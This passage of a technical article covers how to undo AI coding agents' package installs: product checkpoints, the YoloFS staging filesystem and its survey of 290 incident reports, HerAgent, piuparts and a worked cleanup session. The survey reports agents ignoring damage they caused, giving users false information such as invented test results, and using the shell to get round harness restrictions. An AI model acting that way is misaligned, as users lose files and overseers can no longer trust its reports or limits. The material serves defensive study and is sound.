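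Kilo Code's design is better at removing files that hooks plant in the project. A revert would delete a new `.claude/settings.json` like the one in the Tensorlake attack, unless the project ignores the `.claude` folder. Claude Code and Kiro would leave the file there. None of these features stops a background process, so a detached hook could write the file again.

### Undoing can delete the record

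Returning to a checkpoint can also delete the best record of the install, the agent's transcript. Kilo Code hides the messages after the chosen point, including the install commands, and permanently deletes them once the user sends a new message. Kiro discards the later conversation when it restores a checkpoint, so the conversation no longer shows that the agent replaced the global TypeScript compiler, even though the new compiler is still installed.

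Claude Code's "Restore code" option is the best choice after an install because it keeps the conversation, which contains the install commands. In the other two products, the user should save those commands before going back.

Checkpoints also expire. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the last checkpoint. In Kilo Code, an hourly clean-up may delete snapshots older than seven days. If a global upgrade broke another project three weeks later, the snapshot from before the upgrade might be gone, even if Kilo's snapshots had covered global packages.

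### The 290 reports behind YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS after studying 290 public reports of what can go wrong when agents have access to a user's files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, come mostly from GitHub, and cover 13 agent products. Of the 290, 158 described harm that had happened, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any harm.

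Among the 207 reports of harm or attacks, 42% involved files outside the project. System files accounted for 15%, the user's own files for 14% and secrets for 13%. Git and project snapshots would have been little help in these cases. Some involved installs. One agent corrupted the settings file while installing an MCP server, then deleted the file, along with all the user's server settings and tokens. Another removed the entire toolchain while trying to fix a missing header file. The study has no separate count of installs, so it can't show how common such accidents are.

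The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports where its reaction is known. It acknowledged the damage in 21% and gave the user false information, such as invented test results, in 11%. Where the outcome is known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

These percentages describe reported cases, so they don't show how often agents cause harm. People tend to report dramatic losses, and they can only report harm that someone noticed. Among the reports where it is known whether the user noticed immediately, 83% said they did. A changed shell profile or an overwritten global tool is easier to miss, so the sample probably contains too few of these cases.

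The study also explains why command filters often fail. In 77 reports, the agent used the shell to get around a restriction on the harness's own tools, for example by reading a blocked file with `cat`. In 52, a filter checked a command's text and missed its effect. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the filesystem should provide the protection, since it handles every file operation, whichever command caused it.

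### How YoloFS holds an install back

YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the entire disk. When a command opens a file for writing, YoloFS copies the file and writes all changes to the copy. If a command deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as absent. The agent's commands work with the changed files, while the originals stay as they were. At the end, the user lists the changes with `yolo review`. Only the user, not the agent, can then keep them with `yolo commit` or discard them with `yolo abort`.

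In the SQLite example, YoloFS would hold back every file change in the table, including the global compiler, the caches and the profile lines. Other projects would keep using the old TypeScript compiler until the user committed the session. The user's own terminals would also not run a hostile line in `~/.zshrc` before the commit, because they would still read the original file.

By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can then return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in its journal, where the user can still examine them, so the journal is a better record than a transcript.

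Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also has permission rules for files and folders. By default, it prompts the user before a command accesses their home directory. The command waits while the user decides about that particular file, and YoloFS denies access if no answer comes in time. A rule for a folder covers everything inside it. A user could allow `~/.npm` and `~/.cargo`, deny `~/.ssh`, and set `~/.bashrc` to `write-ask`, which lets programs read the file but prompts the user before they change it.

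These rules apply to paths, no matter which program accesses them. If the user permanently allows `~/.npmrc` for npm, an install hook can also read the access token in it. Answering each request separately is safer but means more prompts.

YoloFS has other limits that matter for installs:

- It covers only files. A hook can still send environment variables to a server, since it doesn't need a file to read them.
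- Discarding the files doesn't undo actions elsewhere, such as publishing a package or changing a cloud account. It also wouldn't stop a server that a hook had already started.
- The review may be very long. An install can add thousands of files to `node_modules`, and a single new line in a shell profile is easy to overlook among them.
- It runs only on Linux, and the researchers have connected it to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini.

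Speed isn't a serious obstacle to using YoloFS. In a test that built the Linux kernel and applied a series of changes to it, YoloFS matched the normal filesystem's speed, apart from an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

### How YoloFS did in tests

Zhong and colleagues wrote eleven small tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also did damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. They ran Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4.6) with and without YoloFS, and three other agents without it.

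With YoloFS, Claude noticed the damage and went back to an earlier snapshot in eight of 11 tasks. It accepted the changes in the other three, but they stayed staged, so the user could still reject them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code and Copilot each let the damage happen in ten tasks. Gemini did so in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked to run each command outside its sandbox, but the user couldn't see the hidden damage from its question.

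One of the eleven tasks was an install, and it was among the three that Claude didn't correct. The setup script overwrote `config.json` and `.env` with production defaults. Claude saw both changes and judged them "safe and expected for a dependency installation". An agent expects an install to change many files, so the user still has to review the changes even when the agent has seen the list.

The researchers chose projects with only 10 to 41 lines of code so that agents could easily spot unexpected changes, which made these tasks easier than a real install in that respect. The automatic checks covered only the project folder, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would notice a new line in `~/.bashrc` or a replaced global package. YoloFS should be able to hold back both changes, but there is no evidence yet of how well agents or users review them.

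A second experiment measured how often YoloFS interrupts the user. Each of its 112 routine tasks was a single file operation, such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. The average number of interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4, the same as for Codex. None of the tasks was an install. npm and rustup use several folders in the home directory, so an install would probably cause more interruptions, at least until the user had set rules for those folders.

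### HerAgent: going back to the step that caused the failure

YoloFS can take the agent back to an earlier snapshot, but somebody still has to work out which one. This is difficult with installs, because a wrong choice may not cause an error until much later. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DataHub, a data-management project. An agent successfully installed Node.js 17 at step 7. That version doesn't work with the project's old build tool, but the error appeared only at step 14. Undoing step 13 wouldn't have helped, and starting again would have thrown away several good steps.

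HerAgent is an agent that prepares a project to run inside a Docker container. It first reads the project's files and divides the setup into blocks, such as system packages, the language runtime, the project's dependencies and the test tools. Each block contains the commands for one stage and a check that the stage worked. HerAgent then proceeds like this:

1. It runs a block and its check.
2. If both succeed, it saves the container with `docker commit`, which turns the container's current files into an image that can start new containers.
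3. If either fails, it tries a repair. When a repair works, HerAgent adds it to the block's script and runs the whole block again from the last saved image.
4. If the cause seems to be in an earlier block, it returns to the image from before that block, repairs the block and runs all later ones again.
5. At the end, it runs every block in a clean container and accepts the setup only if this works too.

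In the HerAgent paper's example with the database Apache Cassandra, a command-line tool failed in the fifth block. HerAgent traced the problem to an editable install in the third block, replaced it with a fixed version from the registry and continued from there.

Li and colleagues compared HerAgent with six earlier agents on four benchmarks. The table shows the strongest earlier result with the same model on each benchmark:

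| Benchmark | Earlier agent | HerAgent, same model | HerAgent, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent-Bench (50 projects) | ExecutionAgent, 66.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Repo2Run-Bench (420 projects) | Repo2Run, 86.0% | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| SetupBench (54 projects) | OpenHands, 46.3% | 70.4% | 90.7% |
| Installamatic-Bench (40 projects) | Installamatic, 52.0% | 85.0% | 92.5% |

The other two agents, AutoGPT and SWE-agent, reached 8% and 9%. HerAgent's lead is small on the first two benchmarks, at two projects (four points) on one and about five projects (1.1 points) on the other. HerAgent also counts a project as successful if any of three attempts worked. Its individual attempts on SetupBench succeeded 48% to 65% of the time, so part of its lead over OpenHands may come from retrying. Its lead over Installamatic is more convincing, because that agent had ten attempts.

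HerAgent returned to an earlier block in only 20 cases across the four benchmarks, and 14 of them ended in success.

The HerAgent paper tested a version of the agent that repaired the container when something failed but didn't add the repair to the script. On SetupBench, 66.7% of this version's setups passed their checks in the original container, but only 37.0% worked again in a clean one. So 16 of the 54 projects worked only because of changes missing from the script. With the complete HerAgent, every setup that passed its checks also worked in the clean container.

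`docker commit` saves much more than a product checkpoint, including global packages, caches and shell profiles inside the container. It leaves out running processes and any folders the container shares with the host. A team whose agent works in a container called `agent-run` can save its state before a risky install:

`docker commit agent-run before-install`

If the install goes wrong, `docker run -it before-install bash` starts a new container with the old files. The command has to list any shared folders again, and if the project is in one of them, Git has to restore it.

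### The fresh-container test

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule similar to HerAgent's final step to score agents that build whole programs from vague descriptions. The agent works in a container as administrator, with network access, and may install whatever it needs. For the final tests, the benchmark copies the agent's work into a fresh container made from the same image, without anything the agent installed by hand.

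The instructions tell the agent about this in advance. The agent has to list libraries in the project's manifest and put every other install command, including those for system packages, in the test script. Before finishing, it should delete folders such as `node_modules` and run the tests again.

psycopg2, which needs PostgreSQL's development files to build, shows how this exposes an undeclared install. If an agent installs those files with apt but adds only psycopg2 to `requirements.txt`, all tests pass in its own container, and the build fails in the fresh one. The test finds undeclared global tools, PATH lines and environment variables in the same way, if the project needs them.

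Peng and colleagues don't guarantee a network connection in the fresh container, so a correct install command might fail because it can't download anything. They also count missing dependencies together with other build and runtime errors. The results therefore don't show how often agents forgot to declare an install.

Teams can run a simple version of this test for a Node.js project. It uses only committed files, because `git clone` leaves out everything else:

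```
git clone . /tmp/fresh-copy
docker run --rm -v /tmp/fresh-copy:/app -w /app node:24 \
  sh -c "npm ci && npm test"
```

The test detects missing declarations but not unnecessary changes. An unused package in `package.json` passes, and so does an install hook that edits a shell profile. A malicious hook would run again, so the container shouldn't have access to any credentials.

The test also doesn't check the developer's own machine. If the agent in the SQLite example had worked directly on a laptop, a fresh container with Rust could install everything the project declares and pass all the tests, but the laptop would still have the new global TypeScript compiler and project B's build would still fail.

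## What package managers record and what uninstalling leaves behind

On that laptop, the user has to rely on each package manager's own uninstall command, which can remove only what the package manager recorded, usually a list of files or package versions. That record almost never includes the changes that install hooks make.

### What five package managers record

| Package manager | What it records | Does the record include hook changes? | What uninstalling removes |
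|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Versions and checksums in the lockfile, and its most recent logs; no list of files for each package | No | The package's folder, its command links and any dependencies that nothing else needs |
| pip | Every file it installed, in the package's `RECORD` | No | The files in `RECORD`, but no dependencies |
| dpkg and apt | A file list for each package in `/var/lib/dpkg/info`, and logs in `/var/log/dpkg.log` and `/var/log/apt` | Only the messages that scripts printed, in `/var/log/apt/term.log` | The listed files; with `purge`, also settings and whatever the package's removal script deletes |
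| Homebrew | Version, dependencies and whether the user asked for the package, in `INSTALL_RECEIPT.json` | No | The package's folder and its links |
| conda | A file list for each package and a history of changes, in the environment's `conda-meta` folder | No | The listed files, and any packages that depend on the removed one |

apt's log is the most useful one for tracing an agent's install weeks later, because it includes the command and the user who ran it. An entry in `/var/log/apt/history.log` looks like this, with the version numbers left out:

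```
Start-Date: 2026-11-20  14:02:11
Commandline: apt install -y postgresql
Requested-By: ana (1000)
Install: postgresql:amd64 (...), postgresql-17:amd64 (..., automatic)
```

In apt's logs, `automatic` marks packages that apt added as dependencies. Debian normally keeps these logs for a year, much longer than npm keeps its own.

Homebrew packages can run a step after the install, and uninstalling usually leaves the results of that step in place. On a Mac with an Apple processor, `brew install postgresql@17` creates a database in `/opt/homebrew/var/postgresql@17`. `brew uninstall postgresql@17` deletes the program and leaves the database. This is a sensible default because Homebrew can't download the user's data again, but a later reinstall starts with the old tables and user accounts.

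### npm no longer runs uninstall scripts

Package authors could once give npm a script to undo what their install hooks had done. Debian's copy of the npm 5 manual has an example in which npm runs `scripts/uninstall.js` when the user removes the package. npm dropped support for uninstall scripts in version 7.

npm explains that a script can't tell why npm is removing its package. The user may have uninstalled it directly, or may have uninstalled another package that needed it. A third package may still depend on the same version, or npm may simply be merging two identical copies. If a removal script deleted shared settings from the home folder in the last two cases, it would break a package that is still in use.

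Dropping uninstall scripts also removed one way for hostile code to run, but a package whose install hook edits a shell profile can no longer undo the edit through npm. The author has to supply a separate command, such as `openclaw uninstall`, and the user has to run it before removing the package.

Some old packages still declare an `uninstall` script in their `package.json`, which npm ignores. Someone who has read the script and wants its effect can run it by hand before removing the package:

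```
cd node_modules/some-package
npm run uninstall
```

### What pip uninstall deletes

`pip uninstall` deletes the files listed in the package's `RECORD` and the bytecode Python compiled from them. In a virtual environment, it skips listed files outside the environment. It would have removed LiteLLM's `litellm_init.pth` but not the malware's systemd service.

Before deleting anything, pip prints the paths it would remove. If it finds other files in the package's folder, it lists them under the heading "Would not remove (might be manually added)", which is a good clue to files that a program or a hook created later. An agent will rarely see this list because it normally adds `-y` to skip the confirmation question, which also skips the list. `pip show -f psycopg2` prints the recorded files without removing them.

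pip names two kinds of install that it can't fully remove. Very old packages installed with `python setup.py install` may have left no record of their files, and pip refuses to guess. The other exception is the launcher scripts that `python setup.py develop` creates for a project under development.

Pip also leaves a package's dependencies installed. After `pip uninstall requests`, the environment still contains urllib3, certifi and the other packages that pip installed with requests. Deleting the virtual environment and creating a new one from the lockfile is usually quicker than finding them all.

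### apt remove and apt purge

`apt remove postgresql-17` deletes the package's files except its configuration files, so the old settings still apply after a reinstall. `apt purge` deletes the configuration files too. Neither command deletes settings in users' home folders. `dpkg -l | grep '^rc'` lists packages that were removed but not purged.

npm and pip packages have no equivalent of Debian's `postrm` script. According to Debian's *deb-postrm*, dpkg calls `postrm` once after removing a package and again after purging it, so the author can decide separately what to delete at each stage. The usual mistake is simple: `postinst` creates a configuration or log file, and nobody writes the matching line in `postrm`. A `postrm` script can also fail during a purge because it uses a tool from another package that the user has already removed.

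It isn't always obvious what the script should delete. *What should postrm purge actually do?* (2008), a question on a Debian mailing list, points out that the policy manual explained when dpkg calls the script but not which files it should remove. The writer was sure only about generated configuration files, thought nobody would miss cached data, and was unsure about logs and data collected from users. PostgreSQL's package lets the user decide whether to delete its databases.

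Upgrades also leave files behind. Hertzog (2010), in *The right way to remove an obsolete conffile in a Debian package*, explains that if a new version of a package no longer includes a configuration file, dpkg keeps the old one on disk until the package is purged. The package's author has to remove it explicitly for it to be deleted earlier.

### How piuparts tests removal

Debian checks for such mistakes with a tool called piuparts, which has run on all packages in the distribution since 2005, according to Debian. It compares the whole system before an install with the system after a removal. For one package, the basic test works like this:

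1. piuparts creates a minimal Debian system in a chroot, a folder that the programs running inside it treat as the entire disk.
2. It records every file and folder in that system.
3. It installs the package and its dependencies.
4. It removes them and then purges them.
5. It records the system again and reports anything that has appeared, disappeared or changed.

Two more tests cover upgrades, one from the package's previous version and one from an earlier Debian release. With the option `--install-remove-install`, piuparts removes the package without purging it, then installs it again before the final purge. This tests the scripts on a system that still has the old configuration files, according to the *README* by Wirzenius, who wrote the tool.

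The log in Debian's *pg statviz 1.1 1* (2026) shows a complete piuparts run for a small package that draws charts of PostgreSQL statistics. piuparts installed the package and the more than 100 others it brought in, including Python and several sets of fonts, then purged them all. It found nothing that counted as a failure and finished in 81 seconds.

The test is lenient in some respects. According to Debian's *piuparts(1)* (2023), piuparts ignores files that change in every install, such as dpkg's own status files, and by default anything left in `/tmp`. The pg-statviz run also kept ucf installed throughout. Many removal scripts use this tool, so a script that wrongly assumes ucf is still there during a purge would pass.

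piuparts also never uses the program it installs. The pg-statviz run disabled `/home` and stopped packages from starting services, so it couldn't have found the settings and data that a program writes during normal work. It tests what the package's scripts do, which is the part of an install that corresponds to npm's hooks.

### What piuparts finds

The clearest published figures are in Debian's *sid-strict statistics*, which cover a stricter test of the unstable release that counts leftover files as an error. On 25 November 2026, 73,717 packages had passed and 232 had failed. Of the failures, 113 involved unowned files (those no package lists as its own) and 51 involved files that a package does list. A package can be in both groups. Another 2,614 packages went untested because a dependency had failed.

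The ordinary test only warns about leftovers. Debian's *sid statistics* reports 73,350 passes on 2 December 2025. Of those logs, 9,932 (13.5%) show unowned files after the purge and 4,782 show owned ones. This looks much worse than the strict test's result, but Debian's *Packages with unowned files after purge in sid* warns that the list may contain false positives. A package that leaves files behind also appears in the logs of every package that depends on it. The strict test uses extra scripts to deal with leftovers, and the counts are almost a year apart, so the difference doesn't show that Debian has improved.

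At least 113 Debian packages left files behind when removed, even though Debian has a written rule against it, a removal script for each package that needs one, and a server that tests the result. The rule has also been hard to enforce. According to Debian's *News* page, in February 2010 the testers turned leftover files into warnings in two test suites, partly to concentrate on more serious problems. The strict test followed in December 2016.

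Some leftovers are tiny. A script in Debian's *post_purge_exceptions* deletes one blank line that a set of compatibility libraries leaves in `/etc/ld.so.conf`, which lists where to look for shared libraries. This is like the line an installer adds to `~/.bashrc`, because the package changed a file that it doesn't own and so can't simply delete.

Other leftovers affect how the machine starts. Schneider (2019), in *Debian package does not get removed fully*, ran piuparts on the `.deb` file that the developers of tvheadend, a television server, distribute themselves. After a purge, links to the deleted start-up script remained in `/etc/rc0.d` and similar folders.

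A comparison shows what changed but not which package changed it. In *Major of piuparts failed or blocked for long-standing errors of other packages* (2024), a Debian contributor complains that this makes the results hard to use. For example, the log for xapps-common, a package of shared files for desktop programs, lists eleven unexpected paths left after its purge, including `/root/.ssh/` and several folders under `/var/lib/systemd`. It also lists two missing paths and one changed file. The contributor blames errors in other packages. Debian's strict test reduces the problem with the option `--warn-on-others`, which gives a warning instead of a failure for leftovers from packages that the tester didn't name.

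There seem to be no comparable figures for npm or PyPI, whose packages have no removal scripts to test.

Developers can run piuparts themselves before letting an agent install a `.deb` file from outside Debian:

`sudo piuparts -d trixie --no-upgrade-test ./tool.deb`

This tests the package on Debian 13 and runs its scripts as root. A chroot doesn't reliably contain hostile code, so a suspicious package is safer to test in a disposable virtual machine.

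### Returning to an earlier state with conda and Nix

conda can return an environment to an earlier set of packages, without removing them one at a time. Each change to an environment creates a numbered revision, and conda provides two commands to list the revisions and go back to one:

```
conda list --name myenv --revisions
conda install --name myenv --revision 11
```

In an example from the blogger Wilson, revision 10 added six packages, revision 11 upgraded the image library libpng from 1.6.17 to 1.6.22, and revision 12 removed gdal, a library for maps. Going back to revision 11 would reinstall gdal and keep the newer libpng.

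The history is a plain text file that also records the commands, so it can show what an agent typed. Keefe notes that rolling back adds a new entry without erasing earlier ones, but that a cloned environment starts a new history and doesn't include the original's.

Conda revisions cover only the packages that conda installed in that environment. If the agent also ran `pip install` there, those packages aren't in the revision list and conda won't restore their old versions. Restoring a revision also doesn't remove files that a package's own scripts wrote, or the block that `conda init` added to the shell profile. Conda may have to download old packages again, which fails if the server has deleted them.

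Nix, a package manager for Linux and macOS, goes further by never replacing an installed package. It puts each version in its own read-only folder under `/nix/store`, with a name that includes a hash of everything that went into the build. The user's set of programs, called a profile, is a collection of links to these folders. Each install, upgrade or removal creates a new collection, called a generation, and leaves the old one in place. These commands list the generations and return to the previous one:

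```
nix-env --list-generations
nix-env --rollback
```

Nix rolls back by switching one link, so the rollback is instant and can't stop halfway. If TypeScript had come from Nix, returning to version 4.9.5 would not have required downloading it or remembering which version the laptop had before. Nix also avoids most changes made by hooks, because on Linux it normally builds packages in a sandbox that can't reach the home folder, and it has no hook that runs as the user after the install.

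Nix rollbacks have limits similar to conda's, though. They don't change anything that npm, pip or rustup installed. They also leave data alone, so if a new version of a database program has converted its files to a new format, the old version may be unable to read them. Generations don't include settings files such as `~/.bashrc` unless the user manages them with an add-on called Home Manager. They also don't cover the edits that the usual Nix installer makes to the system's shell profiles. Running `nix-collect-garbage -d` to free disk space deletes the old generations, so the user can no longer roll back to them.

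### A record of one agent session, before and after

Developers who use npm, pip and apt can compare the machine before and after an install, as piuparts does. The session below and its file counts are invented. The commands are for Bash on Linux.

As in the SQLite example, Ana's agent has to install better-sqlite3, approve and run its install script, and install TypeScript 5.9.3 globally and Rust with rustup. The tests in this version also need a database server, so the agent adds `sudo apt install -y postgresql`. Ana asks it to put all these commands in `install.sh` and not to run them yet.

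She commits her work in the project, closes her editor and stops her other agents, so that nothing else changes files in the meantime. Then she saves copies of her shell profiles and a list of what is on the machine:

```
R=~/install-record
mkdir "$R"
list_files() {
  find ~/.bashrc ~/.profile ~/.npmrc ~/.claude/settings.json \
    ~/.config ~/.local/bin /usr /etc /opt /var/lib \
    ! -type d -printf '%p %s %C@\n' 2>/dev/null | sort
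}
cp -p ~/.bashrc ~/.profile "$R"
npm ls -g --depth=0 > "$R/npm-before.txt"
ps -eo pid,args > "$R/processes-before.txt"
list_files > "$R/files-before.txt"
```

Each line of the file list contains a path, a size and the time of the last change. Linux sets this time itself, so a program can't easily hide an edit by restoring the old date, as it can with the ordinary modification date. The list leaves out the project, which Git covers. It also leaves out folders, so an empty folder won't appear.

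Next, Ana runs the script with a temporary home folder, npm prefix and cache:

```
T=$(mktemp -d ~/trial-home.XXXXXX)
cp -p ~/.bashrc ~/.profile "$T"
env HOME="$T" XDG_CACHE_HOME="$T/cache" \
  npm_config_cache="$T/cache/npm" npm_config_prefix="$T/prefix" \
  PATH="$T/prefix/bin:$PATH" bash install.sh
```

These variables apply only to the script, because the agent's harness needs the real home folder for its login and settings. npm now installs TypeScript into the temporary prefix and leaves the compiler that other projects use unchanged. rustup puts Rust in the temporary home and edits the copies of the shell profiles. apt ignores the variables and still installs PostgreSQL system-wide.

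After a few minutes, Ana makes a second list and compares:

```
list_files > "$R/files-after.txt"
diff "$R/files-before.txt" "$R/files-after.txt"
diff "$R/.bashrc" "$T/.bashrc"
git status --ignored
```

The second `diff` shows the line that rustup would have added to her real profile. She sorts the results into four groups:

| Where | New files | Changed files | What caused it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
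| Tracked files in the project | 0 | 3 | The agent and npm | Keep |
| `node_modules` | 1,312 | 0 | npm and better-sqlite3's install script | Keep |
| Caches in the temporary home | 845 | 0 | npm and the install script | Delete |
| Rust in the temporary home | 19,400 | 2 | rustup | Delete, then install it properly |
| TypeScript in the temporary prefix | 130 | 0 | `npm install -g` | Delete, then add it to the project |
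| `/usr`, `/etc` and `/var/lib` | 2,210 | 14 | apt and PostgreSQL's scripts | Delete with `apt purge` |
| The real `~/.bashrc` | 0 | 1 | The agent's editing tool | Restore from the copy |
| Environment variables, including a GitHub token | – | – | Any install script could read them | Cannot be undone |

The agent changed the real `~/.bashrc` even though the home folder was redirected. While writing the script, it used its editing tool to add a line with the database's address. That tool belongs to the harness, which still used the real home folder.

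### Cleaning up in the right order

Ana begins with whatever is still running, since a live process can write its files again after she deletes them. She has decided to run PostgreSQL in a container, so she purges the packages that the `Install:` line of apt's log lists for this session. This also stops the server. `apt autoremove --purge` would be shorter, but it could remove packages that were already unused before the session. She then compares the current processes with the earlier list and looks for any that started from the temporary folder:

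`pgrep -af "$T"`

Next, Ana checks her settings by running `diff "$R/.bashrc" ~/.bashrc`. If the agent's line is the only difference, she copies the old file back. If she has since added something herself, restoring the copy would erase it, so she deletes only the agent's line.

After that she deletes the temporary home with `rm -rf "$T"`. She couldn't simply have moved Rust from there to her real home folder, because toolchains and Python environments often contain the full path where they were installed. She runs rustup again without the redirection, knowing which line it will add, and adds TypeScript to the project with `npm install --save-dev`. The main drawback of this method is that repeating the installs takes time and bandwidth.

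Finally, she makes a third list and compares it with the first. Apart from Rust's line in the profiles, the differences should mostly be apt and dpkg records, which piuparts also ignores. Anything else is a real leftover. Running `dpkg -S` on its path shows whether a package owns it.

If the second list had shown something hostile, such as an unfamiliar service that checks a GitHub token, the order of steps for the keyv worm would apply instead, starting with disconnecting the machine.

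### Where the comparison can fail

Other programs can change files between the two lists. Ubuntu often installs security updates automatically, and files changed by an update during the session would appear among PostgreSQL's. The dates in apt's log help separate the two. Changes made by a second agent in another terminal are harder to distinguish, because its `npm install -g` looks the same as the first one's.

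A background process can make changes after the second list is taken. Waiting a few minutes before taking it catches most slow installers, such as the detached processes of claw_messenger, but not a program that waits until the next day or restart. The output of `crontab -l` and `systemctl --user list-unit-files` is also worth saving before and after the install, because it shows commands that the system will start later.

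The redirection also isn't a security barrier, because a hook can open `/home/ana/.ssh` by its full path, whatever `HOME` contains. `sudo` normally discards the variables, so `sudo npm install -g` writes to the real global folder. The redirection can also break existing tools. If Rust is already in the real home folder, `cargo` can't find the compiler until someone sets `RUSTUP_HOME` to the old location. npm no longer finds the token in `~/.npmrc`, which is an advantage when the project doesn't need the token but may prevent private packages from installing.

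Both lists omit files in system folders that an ordinary user can't look into, such as PostgreSQL's data folder. The lists and copies also belong to the user who runs the install, so a hostile hook could alter them, and a copy on another machine is safer. A filesystem snapshot from before the install, or a trace of the install's system calls with a tool such as `strace`, can supply the same information.

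Comparing files can't show which secrets a program has read, because reading a file or an environment variable doesn't change the file list. In Ana's session, better-sqlite3's install script could have read the GitHub token, although there is no sign that it did. She may reasonably accept that risk for a well-known package, but if she doesn't trust one of the packages, she should replace the token. Next time, she can keep the token out of the script's environment by adding `-u GITHUB_TOKEN` after `env` in the command that runs `install.sh`.
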